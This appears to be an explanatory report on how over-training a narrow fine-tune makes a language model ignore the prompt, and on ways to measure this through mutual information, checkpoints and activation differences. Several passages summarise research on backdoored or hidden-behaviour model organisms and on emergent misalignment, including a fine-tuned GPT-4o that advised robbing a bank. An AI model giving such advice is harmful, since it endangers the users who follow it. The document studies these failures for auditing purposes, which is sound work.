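# Over-training a narrow fine-tune until the model ignores the prompt, and how to detect it

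## How a model is fine-tuned on a single behaviour

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In a narrow fine-tune, all the examples show one behaviour or subject, such as a company's tone of voice or a habit of flattering the user. A few dozen examples can be enough to teach it. If training goes on too long, the model can begin to produce the behaviour in every reply without answering what the user asked. A developer who checks only for the behaviour can easily miss this failure, because the behaviour is present in every reply.

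A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program builds a reply by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text (pretraining) and then, for a chat product, on conversations. In this report, "base model" means the model before the narrow fine-tune, and "pretrained-only" means a model with no chat training. The base model is usually already a chat model and can answer ordinary questions.

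### From examples to changed weights

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs, each made up of a prompt and a response that the developer wants the model to imitate. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten pairs, reports improvements with 50 to 100, and recommends starting with 50 good ones.

Training raises the probability that the model gives to the chosen response. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the response, and $\theta$ for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss on one pair is then

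$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before position $t$. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, state the same objective the other way up, as a sum of log-probabilities to maximise over the whole dataset. A response token to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds about 0.11, and at 1 it adds nothing. The loss therefore falls as the model becomes more certain of the exact wording in the training responses.

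The sum covers only the response tokens. The prompt, which appears after the bar in the formula, can change the model's predictions, but training does not reward the model for predicting the prompt itself. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for an open-source training tool, this is the default for data with separate prompts and completions, but users have to turn on a setting to get the same effect with whole conversations. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) treats this convention, which gives prompt tokens a weight of 0 and response tokens a weight of 1, as one of many options. It proposes other weights, partly out of concern that full weight on the responses may make a model overfit to patterns that many of them share. All the responses in a narrow fine-tune share such a pattern.

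The training program works through the data in batches of a few pairs. For each batch, it computes the loss, calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce it, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Each update is called a step, and the learning rate sets how large the adjustment is. An epoch is one complete pass through the dataset. Sixty pairs in batches of four make 15 steps per epoch, so after three epochs the program has taken 45 steps and used every response three times. The sample job in OpenAI's guide is more intensive. It trains on ten pairs about the weather for ten epochs with a batch size of one, so it takes 100 steps and uses every response ten times.

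How far a model moves from its starting point depends on the learning rate as well as the number of steps. A run with a high learning rate can change the model more in 45 steps than a run with a low one does in 200. OpenAI's service lets users scale the rate with a multiplier, and its *Create fine-tuning job* page notes that a smaller value may help avoid overfitting. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends adding one or two epochs if the model does not follow the training data closely enough, and removing one or two if its output becomes less diverse than expected. Imitating a style or persona is a task with a wide range of good completions, and OpenAI says the loss of diversity is more common in such tasks.

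A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at a given step. OpenAI's service saves one at the end of each epoch, in case the model improves at first and then memorises the dataset instead of learning something that carries over to new prompts, which OpenAI calls overfitting. Going back to an earlier checkpoint is a simple form of early stopping. However, the service keeps checkpoints from only the last three epochs. After a ten-epoch job, the oldest one left is from the end of epoch eight, so if overfitting began in epoch four, all three checkpoints are overfitted.

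### Training a small addition instead of the whole model

Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method, in which Hu and colleagues freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learn two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product they add to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is a small number such as 4, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the addition. The number of values to learn drops from $dk$ to $r(d+k)$. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, a size used in GPT-3, it drops from about 151 million to 98,304 at rank 4.

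Training begins with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the product $BA$ is zero and the model is initially identical to the base model. Subtracting the addition, usually called an adapter, restores the original weights. This makes it possible to test the same prompts before and after the fine-tune with one set of stored weights.

A LoRA adapter can do a lot of damage despite its small size. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a series of experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided a few details were right. It fell behind when the data exceeded what the adapter could hold and, in some settings, when the batches were large. It also did worse when applied only to the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. Even at rank 1, an adapter for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has about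 three million parameters, which should be ample for a few dozen short replies that all do the same thing. The supervised experiments measured loss, mostly over a single epoch, so they are evidence of how much an adapter can learn, not of whether the replies still addressed the prompts. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a developer who reuses a LoRA learning rate for full fine-tuning will start with steps far too large.

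### Why developers train one behaviour

The most common reasons for fine-tuning a model on a single behaviour are modest commercial ones. A company may want its assistant to write in the house style or keep up a persona. OpenAI's example is Marv, a chatbot that is factual but also sarcastic. In the training data, a user asks who wrote *Romeo and Juliet* and Marv replies, "Oh, just some guy named William Shakespeare." The fine-tune is meant to teach sarcasm, but the reply still names Shakespeare, and Marv would be useless if it stopped giving correct answers.

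Safety researchers also fine-tune models on a single behaviour to create model organisms, which are models with a known, unusual property that they can study. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of methods for uncovering hidden behaviour, trained models to show one of 14 behaviours each. These include constantly flattering the user, growing more peppy as the conversation goes on, and becoming more and more defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. Because the researchers know which behaviour they trained into each model, they can check whether an auditing method finds it.

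*How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should judge a model organism of this kind against its base model. It must show the target behaviour reliably and stay about as capable as the kind of model they want to understand. If it loses its general chat ability, it is no longer informative about capable models that acquired their behaviour naturally. According to the paper's table of earlier work, *Auditing Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) and *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) reported how often the target behaviour appeared but not general chat ability, although *Sleeper Agents* did test stored knowledge. Those models may still have answered their users, but the published measurements are not enough to tell.

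Some narrow fine-tunes have effects far outside their subject. Emergent misalignment, a term from Betley and colleagues, is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed or harmful examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues stress in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that it is uneven across test questions. For OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they asked the resulting model for ten quick ways to get money, it answered the question, but with terrible advice that began with robbing a bank.

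### An invented example: the model that recommends tea

Suppose a developer wants a chat model to recommend tea in every reply, and fine-tunes it on prompt-response pairs in which every response does so. None of the pairs is about bicycles. The developer saves checkpoints during training and asks each one, "How do I fix a flat bicycle tyre?" This example is invented, including the replies below.

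| State of the model | Reply |
|---|---|
| Under-trained | To fix the flat, take the wheel off the bicycle, lever the tyre over the rim, patch the hole in the inner tube and pump it up again. |
| As intended | To fix the flat, lever the tyre over the rim and patch the hole in the inner tube. Put the kettle on while the glue dries: a cup of tea makes the wait pleasant. |
| Over-trained | Few things are as comforting as a good cup of tea. Warm the pot first, choose a strong Assam and let it steep for four minutes. |

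The under-trained model is still a good assistant but has not yet picked up the new habit, while the over-trained model has the habit and little else. A script that searches the replies for the word "tea" would reject the under-trained model and give the over-trained one the same passing score as the model the developer wanted. The over-trained model no longer gives the repair advice that the base model could give, and nobody thought to test for it.

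One such reply proves little, since any model may go off topic once. The developer should worry if a question about tax returns gets the same praise of Assam. That would suggest low prompt dependence, meaning that the distribution of responses hardly changes when the prompt does.

### A case from a developer forum

In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum called *Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 / GPT-4o breaking context, looping, or clinging to training patterns*, a user described models that resembled the tea model. The user had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on about 60 training examples, with ten more for validation, all in Korean, to teach a particular style and persona but no new knowledge. The fine-tuned models drifted out of context and gave unrelated or nonsensical answers. They looped even when told not to, copied patterns from the training data excessively, and stuck to the previous topic after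 the user had changed the subject. By the user's account, the base models never did any of this.

Two suggestions in the replies follow from the idea that training had gone too far. One was to try a checkpoint from an earlier step, and the other was to train again with a fixed number of epochs, such as three, and a lower learning-rate multiplier, such as 0.4. Participants also suggested other possible causes. The user might have trained the model on short exchanges and then held long conversations with it, or the training examples might have included a system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) that the user left out of the chat. Another participant suspected the temperature, the setting that controls how often the model draws unlikely tokens, and had found that fine-tuned models do worse at the high default.

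This single, unverified report gives no sample outputs, number of epochs, learning rate or failure count, so it cannot show that over-training was the cause. It does make it plausible that a small style fine-tune of ordinary size can fail this way, since 60 examples is well within the range in which OpenAI reports improvements. The suspicion about mismatched conversations has some support, because OpenAI recommends keeping training examples in the format the model will meet in use and including in each one the instructions that worked best before fine-tuning. The symptoms also differ, since a model that keeps to the previous topic is still responding to something the user wrote, though to the wrong part, while the tea model ignores the user's text entirely.

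The user could have told these explanations apart fairly cheaply by putting the same single questions to the base model and to each saved checkpoint, with the system message from training and a low temperature. If the earlier copies had answered and the later ones had not, over-training would be the likely cause. If every copy had answered single questions and failed only in long conversations, the mismatch would be the likely cause. Nobody in the thread reported running this comparison or said whether any of the advice helped. Little time remains to try it on the same models, because OpenAI plans to close self-serve fine-tuning to its remaining customers on 6 January 2027 and to shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, along with their fine-tuned versions, eight days later.

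## What counts as ignoring the prompt

Because one off-topic reply proves little, the definition of the failure has to cover the whole distribution of replies. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $p(x)$ for how often users send that prompt. The overall probability of the reply is then

$$p(y) = \sum_x p(x)\,p(y \mid x).$$

A model ignores the prompt completely if the prompt has no effect on the probability of any reply, meaning $p(y \mid x) = p(y)$ for every prompt $x$ and reply $y$. Over-training can push a model towards this state by making its distributions for different prompts more alike, until they are all close to $p(y)$. Most models won't reach it, so a useful definition has to allow for degrees.

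### Prompt dependence in bits

Mutual information provides that scale:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_x p(x) \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}.$$

For each prompt, the inner sum is zero if the replies follow the overall distribution, and it grows as the replies depart from that distribution. The outer sum averages over prompts. The result is the average number of bits of information that a reply gives about its prompt.

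Suppose a model receives two prompts equally often and has only two replies, A, which suits prompt 1, and B, which suits prompt 2. If each prompt gets its own reply with probability 0.9, A and B are equally common overall, and the reply carries $0.9\log_2(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log_2(0.1/0.5)$, or 0.53 bits, of information about the prompt. If further training makes A more likely than B after both prompts, with probability 0.95 after prompt 1 and 0.75 after prompt 2, the overall probability of A is 0.85 and the information drops to 0.06 bits. If A is equally likely after both prompts, the information is 0. The last column below gives the highest success rate possible when guessing the prompt from the reply alone.

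| Probability of A after prompt 1 | Probability of A after prompt 2 | Mutual information | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 bit | 100% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.06 bits | 60% |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 bits | 50% |

When the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.75, the prompt still has some effect, because B is five times as likely after prompt 2 as after prompt 1. But a user who sends prompt 2 still gets the wrong reply three times out of four.

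The same calculation applies to a model that shows its trained behaviour only some of the time. If it gives a stock reply C half the time, whatever the prompt, and otherwise replies as before, the information halves, because C reveals nothing about the prompt. The loss is larger if the stock reply is also a real answer to one of the prompts, because the two then look the same. If the model that was right 90% of the time gives A regardless of the prompt in half of all cases, the information falls from 0.53 bits to 0.17.

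### Variety is a separate matter

A model that ignores the prompt need not repeat itself. Entropy, written $H$, measures the variety of replies in bits, and total variety splits into two parts:

$$H(Y) = I(X;Y) + H(Y \mid X).$$

$H(Y \mid X)$ is the variety that remains when the same user asks the same question again. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) applied this identity to the reasoning text that agents, which are models that act in several steps, write before each action. Each of the identity's two parts can be high or low, which gives four combinations.

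| | Text changes with the prompt | Text hardly changes with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Varied text for one prompt | Diverse reasoning, the desired state | Template collapse: many wordings of the same stock text |
| Nearly identical text for one prompt | Compressed reasoning: one fixed text per prompt | Low-entropy collapse: one fixed text for everything |

In Wang and colleagues' training runs, estimated mutual information fell well before the agents' success rate did, while the variety of responses to a single prompt stayed high. A developer who monitored only variety would have had no warning. Across runs, their best estimate of mutual information had a modest correlation of 0.39 with task success, while measures of variety had slightly negative correlations. These results support the distinction between variety and prompt dependence. They do not show how often template collapse happens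 in a supervised fine-tune, because the runs used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes instead of supplying responses to imitate.

Mode collapse is too little variety in a model's replies to the same prompt. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that the effective number of different meanings among the replies to a prompt fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 over the stages of training that turn a pretrained model into a chat model. On some maths problems, 16 sampled answers were hardly more diverse than one. A model can lose this variety and still depend fully on the prompt, because it can solve one problem the same way 16 times and then solve the next problem differently.

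Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured mode collapse by collision probability, the chance that two independent replies to the same prompt are identical:

$$C = \sum_y p(y \mid x)^2.$$

One measure of variety is the model's collision probability divided by that of the people it was meant to imitate. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the people, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices. The gap between the two collision probabilities provably cannot exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the model's, so a model that imitates people closely enough must also match their variety.

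Skobelev and colleagues fitted 10,000 small models to each of two artificial languages whose true probabilities were known. They found both too much variety and too little, depending on the language and the amount of data. In another experiment, they fine-tuned four chat models with LoRA on answers to three opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked one question with fixed options. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four models had ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey. The last experiment used human solutions to programming problems and measured structural similarity instead of exact matches. The models' median ratios initially ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, on both sides of the human level, and fine-tuning moved all of them towards that level.

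Small datasets could make matters worse. The fourth chat model, Qwen3.5-2B, started at 0.99 on one survey and rose to 2.22 early in the sweep of dataset sizes before it recovered. The survey models settled at 3,000 examples, so a developer with only a few dozen can't count on the benefit that larger datasets brought. The surveys also recorded a range of human answers to each question, while the responses in a narrow fine-tune may all be similar. A model that matched them perfectly would then have little variety.

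A model can have a perfect collision ratio of 1 and still ignore the prompt. Suppose people choose A 90% of the time after prompt 1 and B 90% of the time after prompt 2, while the model chooses A 90% of the time after both. The collision probability is 0.82 in every case, so the ratio is 1. Skobelev and colleagues also compared the full answer distributions, which showed that the survey models were not doing this on any large scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median distance from the human answers was between 0.32 and 0.76 before fine-tuning and between 0.06 and 0.11 after training on all the data. In the example, the distance for prompt 2 is 0.8.

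### Losing part of the prompt

A prompt has several features that can affect the reply, including its language $L$, its topic $T$ and the particular request $R$. If these together identify the prompt, the chain rule of mutual information splits prompt dependence between them:

$$I(X;Y) = I(L;Y) + I(T;Y \mid L) + I(R;Y \mid L,T).$$

Suppose a model is asked four equally likely questions in one language, two about bicycles and two about tax. It scores 2 bits if it gives each question its own answer. It scores 1 bit if it gives the same general remarks about cycling for both bicycle questions and the same remarks about tax for both tax questions, although these replies are on topic without answering anyone's question. A model that gives everyone the same speech can also score 1 bit if half the prompts are in Korean and it replies in the user's language. A tester therefore has to compare different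 requests in the same language and on the same topic to find out whether the request still affects the reply.

Some sample replies in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) show that a fine-tuned model can still follow part of a request. When a user asked for a joke, the model consistently gave only the setup, such as asking why the scarecrow won an award. These unfinished jokes were more varied than the jokes it told before fine-tuning. A reader could still tell from one of them what the user had asked for, so mutual information between prompt and reply could remain high. About a third of the model's short stories also ended too soon. The paper describes its reply to "Hello, how are you?" as a deflection, although the reply includes the words "functioning properly", which partly answers the question.

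Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied a loss that affected a single instruction within the prompt. Each of their multiple-choice questions described an everyday decision and offered one option for each side of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards each side of six values, for twelve supervised runs per model. They then tested checkpoints on held-out questions.

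Within a small fraction of the first epoch, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the test questions when the prompt expressed no preference, as intended. As training continued, they became worse at following an explicit instruction to answer from the opposite side. When they failed, they gave the trained side's answer whichever side the instruction named. They were still responding to the rest of the prompt, because Dierking and colleagues averaged the results over both orders of the options, and a model that always picked the first option would have scored as neutral.

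Some checkpoints that no longer chose the opposing option on multiple-choice questions could still argue for that side in free-form answers, so a multiple-choice test alone would have overstated how much they had lost. The ability to argue for that side also declined with further training.

### Other faults that can look the same

A trained behaviour can appear in every reply without making the replies depend less on the prompt. If a model adds the same sentence about tea to each answer, a reader can delete that sentence and identify the question as easily as before, so the mutual information between prompt and reply does not change. It falls only when the behaviour displaces the answer.

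Emergent misalignment differs from ignoring the prompt because it concerns the content of the answers, and harmful advice can depend on the prompt as much as good advice does. For example, the fine-tuned GPT-4o that recommended robbing a bank was answering a question about quick money. Over-training may contribute to both problems, since *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that emergent misalignment appeared after models had nearly finished learning the narrow task.

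Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested how well models with emergent misalignment could still tell assigned personas apart. A persona is part of the prompt, so the study is directly relevant to prompt dependence. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on insecure code, and trained a control version of each on secure code. Every version then played 100 personas, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. As each persona, it rated 30 items about morality from 0 to 5, ten times each, for a total of 30,000 ratings per version.

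Their two measures separate differences between personas from noise within a persona. Susceptibility, $S$, is the standard deviation of the personas' mean ratings on an item, averaged over all items. Robustness is $R = 1/\bar\sigma$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the average standard deviation of a persona's repeated ratings of the same item. After training on insecure code, $S$ rose by 70% on average, while $R$ fell by 75%. If the models had been ignoring the persona, the means would have converged and $S$ would have fallen towards zero. The ratings also moved to the ends of the scale. GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of cases before fine-tuning, in 73% after training on insecure code and in 48% after training on secure code.

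The persona therefore still influenced the answers, but more crudely and less stably. The product $SR$ is the ratio of the spread between personas to the noise within them, and the average changes imply that it fell to roughly 0.43 of its original value. A single rating would then be less informative about the persona behind it, although this is a rough calculation from averages and not a measurement of mutual information. The secure-code versions lost 60% of their robustness, so most of the instability came with fine-tuning, whether or not the data were harmful.

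Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge or skills when a model is trained on something new. It differs from ignoring the prompt: a model that has forgotten how to mend a tyre may give useless advice about tyres, but its advice still depends on the question. Costa and Vicente tested for broad losses with 228 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and found no statistically detectable decline after training on insecure code. They also gave three versions of GPT-4o shuffled tables that matched letters to numbers and asked for the number beside a given letter. All three answered correctly 300 times out of 300. The right answer depended entirely on the table, so the fine-tuned versions could still use the prompt, at least in a simple task.

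A model can also ignore part of a prompt without having forgotten how to respond to it. In the study of cultural values, the final Llama-3.1 checkpoints had almost entirely stopped following instructions to take the other side. Dierking and colleagues then gave them a little more training on a related task, identifying the option that expressed a given side. The models soon followed the instructions on over 90% of new questions and mostly kept their trained default. This quick recovery suggests that the ability had been suppressed rather than erased. The evidence is not conclusive, because the two tasks used similar wording and some of the improvement may have carried over from the related task.

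Incoherence is a fault in the text itself, so a garbled reply can still contain the answer to the user's question, while a fluent essay can be unrelated to it. A model that Costa and Vicente excluded from their main comparison shows how easily incoherence can be confused with ignoring the prompt. After one epoch of training on code, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered most open-ended questions with code, and only 18 of 240 replies from the insecure version were fit for scoring. An automatic judge's average coherence rating fell from 96.0 out of 100 to 7.4 for the insecure version and 28.1 for the harmless control, though the replies may have been sound as code. This resembles a trained behaviour displacing the answer more closely than anything in the persona ratings does. But code can answer a question, for example by printing the reply, so the low ratings do not show how much the model still depended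 on the prompt.

### Hard cases

The mutual information between prompt and reply measures whether the reply changes with the prompt, but not whether the reply is useful. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse everything, and it responds to every prompt with the same sentence. The mutual information is zero, so the model ignores the prompt completely, as the developer intended. Low prompt dependence is a failure only if the model was supposed to answer. If each refusal names the request, as in "I can't help with bicycle tyres", prompt dependence is high, but the replies are no more useful to the user.

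A one-word answer can depend fully on the prompt without sharing any of its words, such as "Paris" when the user asks for the capital of France and "Rome" when the user asks for Italy's. But short answers limit the number of bits a model can score. Given 100 equally likely yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes", a model that gets every one right scores 1 bit out of a possible 6.6. If the correct answer is always "yes", it scores 0, the same as a model that says "yes" to everything. No fixed number of bits can mark failure, so a tester needs questions whose good answers differ, and the base model's score on those same questions for comparison.

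The definition fails when a reply repeats the question and then ignores it. Suppose the model writes, "You asked how to fix a flat bicycle tyre," and then praises Assam for three paragraphs. Anyone can identify the prompt from this reply, so the mutual information is as high as it can be, even though the reply doesn't answer the question. The definition works only if $y$ stands for the part of the reply after the restatement. That part is the same for every prompt, so its mutual information with the prompt is zero. A test that counts shared words must also exclude the restatement, since a copied question contains every word of the prompt.

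## Why further training can weaken the prompt's influence

Training can lower the loss of a narrow fine-tune without making any use of the prompt. An argument with four premises leads from there to a model whose replies depend less on what the user asked:

1. The training responses share some content, such as praise of tea.
2. A shift that makes this content likelier after every prompt lowers the loss on it.
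3. No training example penalises the shift.
4. Further steps enlarge the shift.

In a narrow fine-tune, the training responses may all share a feature, such as recommending tea. The training loss depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in those responses, so a model that recommends tea for every prompt can have the same loss as one that recommends it only for prompts like those in the training data. An example with a tea-free response would separate the two models, but the developer's dataset has none. As long as the probability of "tea" in the training responses is below 1, raising it further lowers the loss.

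### A toy model with two weights

Suppose the chance that a reply contains the trained phrase is

$$p(x) = \sigma(b + wx), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x = +1$ for a question about what to drink and $x = -1$ for a question about a flat tyre. The weight $b$ is the shift that applies to every prompt, and $w$ is the effect of the prompt. Before fine-tuning, $b = 0$ and $w = 2$, so the chance of the phrase is 0.12 after the tyre question and 0.88 after the drinks question.

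If $b$ rises to 6 and $w$ stays at 2, the chances become 0.982 and 0.9997. Switching prompts now changes the chance by less than two percentage points, down from 76. If the two prompts are equally common, the mutual information between the prompt and the presence of the phrase drops from 0.47 bits to 0.008. The odds of the phrase are still about 55 times as high after the drinks question, because $w$ has not changed, but both chances are so close to 1 that they barely differ. Lowering $b$ again would fully restore the prompt's influence, which may be why the models that Dierking and colleagues retrained recovered so quickly.

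Training does not leave $w$ alone, however. Every training response contains the phrase, so the loss on one example is $-\log p(x)$. Write $p_+$ and $p_-$ for the chances after the drinks and tyre questions. With equal numbers of both and a learning rate $\eta$, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

$$\Delta b = \frac{\eta}{2}\big[(1-p_+) + (1-p_-)\big], \qquad \Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{2}\,(p_+ - p_-).$$

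The shift $b$ always grows, and $w$ shrinks as long as the phrase is more likely after the drinks question than after the tyre question. This is because the tyre examples have the higher loss and so dominate the update, and a smaller $w$ makes the phrase more likely after the tyre question. The table shows how both weights change during training with very small steps. The amount of training is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

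| Amount of training | $b$ | $w$ | Chance after tyre question | Chance after drinks question | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.47 bits |
| 5 | 1.66 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.06 bits |
| 20 | 3.00 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.002 bits |
| 100 | 4.60 | 0.06 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.00002 bits |

Here the prompt loses influence through both routes at once, and at $b = 3$ it has already lost more than it did at $b = 6$ with $w$ fixed. Lowering $b$ would no longer restore that influence, because $w$ is close to zero.

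The table also shows a weakness in the fourth premise. Going from 20 to 100 units of training adds only 1.6 to $b$, because the updates shrink as the probabilities approach 1. Much of the damage in this toy example happens while the model is still learning the phrase, and very little long afterwards. Real runs may behave differently because Adam, a common training algorithm, rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so small gradients do not always produce small steps.

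The toy model doesn't cover the rest of the reply, where each token depends on the ones before it. If a constant shift makes the model open with "Few things are as comforting as", the most likely continuation is more text about comfort and tea, whatever the question was. The position of the shared content in the training responses should therefore matter a good deal. A shift in the opening words could displace the whole answer, while a shift in a closing sentence would leave it intact.

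### What protects the answer

If each training response also answers its question, the prompt helps the model predict the answer's tokens, which count toward the loss. The lowest average loss a model can reach is $H(Y)$, the entropy of the training responses, without the prompt and $H(Y \mid X)$ with it. The difference is $I(X;Y)$, the mutual information between prompts and responses in the training data. For 60 prompts with 60 different responses, it is $\log_2 60$, or 5.9 bits per example. If the 60 responses are interchangeable speeches about Assam, it is zero. OpenAI's example for the sarcastic chatbot Marv names Shakespeare, so a model that ignored the question would predict it badly. Ignoring the question would not raise the loss on a dataset of pure tea praise, so the same number of steps could do serious damage there and none on a dataset like Marv's.

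The protection has two gaps. During training, the model predicts each token of the response from the correct tokens before it (teacher forcing). After "lever the tyre over the", the word "rim" is easy to predict without the question. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a list of a country's five top goalscorers. Once the first name is there, a model can infer the rest without using the country named in the prompt. The prompt may therefore help mostly with predicting the first few tokens of the answer, which are also the tokens that a shared opening would replace.

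The other gap is that a model can gain the 5.9 bits through memorisation. It only has to tell the 60 training prompts apart and recall the response to each, which does not guarantee a sensible answer to a new prompt.

Some evidence from broader fine-tuning supports the idea that the training data determine how much a model uses what the user supplies. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* compared training examples that came with a text to work from and examples that did not. Models trained with such texts attended to them more strongly and grounded their answers in them better. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) studied chat models that had lost some of their ability to extract information from a text in the prompt. In their 2024 preprint, the researchers reported that instructions that depended on earlier context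 were rare in all three datasets they examined, and took this as support for the hypothesis that models learn from such data to give the user's tokens less weight. This is weak support, since the rarity also fits other explanations. They found more direct evidence when they marked the context-dependent examples with an indicator during training, which improved performance on context-dependent tasks.

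### A constant bias in real models

The shift $b$ has a counterpart in real models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) examined 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, about baking a cake for example, from synthetic documents. Six had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, and showed emergent misalignment. Another six played a guessing game in which they kept a word secret, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

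The researchers gave each organism and its base model the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text, unrelated to the fine-tuning. They recorded the activations, which are the numbers a layer computes for each token, at the middle layer and for the first five tokens. For token position $j$, they then averaged the difference over all $N$ samples:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{i,j}\right).$$

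Averaging the differences across texts tends to cancel out those that vary from text to text, leaving the part of the change that occurs regardless of the input.

Minder and colleagues interpreted this vector in two main ways. The first was Patchscope, which inserts a vector into the model's own processing and reads off which tokens the model then predicts. Depending on the type of organism and the model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens related to the fine-tune's subject, such as "culinary" for the organism with false beliefs about cakes. The second was steering, in which they added a multiple of the vector to the activations at every token while the model responded to 20 everyday requests. The steered replies resembled the fine-tuning data. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model mentioned cats as well as coffee, and the finance model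 promoted high-growth stocks.

Steering shows that a large enough constant shift can displace an answer. But the researchers chose the size of the shift, using the largest multiple that left the text coherent, so the result doesn't show whether extra training steps would produce a shift that large.

Minder and colleagues tested how much information the vectors contained by having an agent based on GPT-5 guess what each organism had trained on. A grader scored the guesses from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the broad subject. With the Patchscope and steering results and five questions to the models, the agent scored at least 2 for 91% of the organisms. An agent with 50 questions but without those results scored at least 2 for only 39%. The agent gave detailed descriptions, which earned at least a 4, for 30% of the organisms with the vectors and 1% without them.

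The agent that could only ask questions did very well on the guessing-game models, whose replies openly named the game, but over the whole set it failed more often than it succeeded. If the organisms had talked about cakes or stocks after every prompt, 50 questions would have been more than enough to find out. For most organisms, the bias was plain in the activations but hard to see in the replies. The study therefore shows a constant bias inside the models, but it doesn't show that they stopped responding to the prompt.

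Minder and colleagues suspected that the bias was a form of overfitting, and tested this by removing it. At every token, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lay along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part from the base model:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{fine-tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}.$$

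If the bias only helps with the fine-tuning data, removing it should raise the loss there and lower it on other text. The researchers tested this on organisms with false facts from three model families. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose for all three. On unrelated text, it fell for Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 but rose slightly for Gemma 3, by about as much as when the researchers replaced activations along comparison directions. They think fine-tuning had changed Gemma's activations so much that any replacement was disruptive. The results support the second premise, since a shift that did not depend on the input lowered the training loss in all three families and raised the loss on other text in two of them.

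The third premise also implies that mixing unrelated examples into the training data should shrink the shift, because those examples should penalise it. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 fine-tuning samples and added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Adding 4,000 was enough to weaken the traces considerably, and with 40,000, no agent averaged more than 2 for any of the models. The Llama model lost the bias almost entirely with 4,000 added samples, but it also learned the false facts less well. This trade-off was milder for Qwen and Gemma. Training on fewer fine-tuning samples also reduced the bias and weakened the false beliefs. That fits the premise that further training enlarges the shift, although a smaller dataset differs from a shorter run on the same data.

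Broader training left a weaker trace. Fine-tuning on a somewhat wider domain left a fainter one, and ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. The researchers also compared the organisms with pretrained-only models instead of chat models, so that the difference included all the chat training. The agent still identified the narrow subject about as well, which means the late, narrow fine-tune had left a stronger trace in the activations than the much broader training before it.

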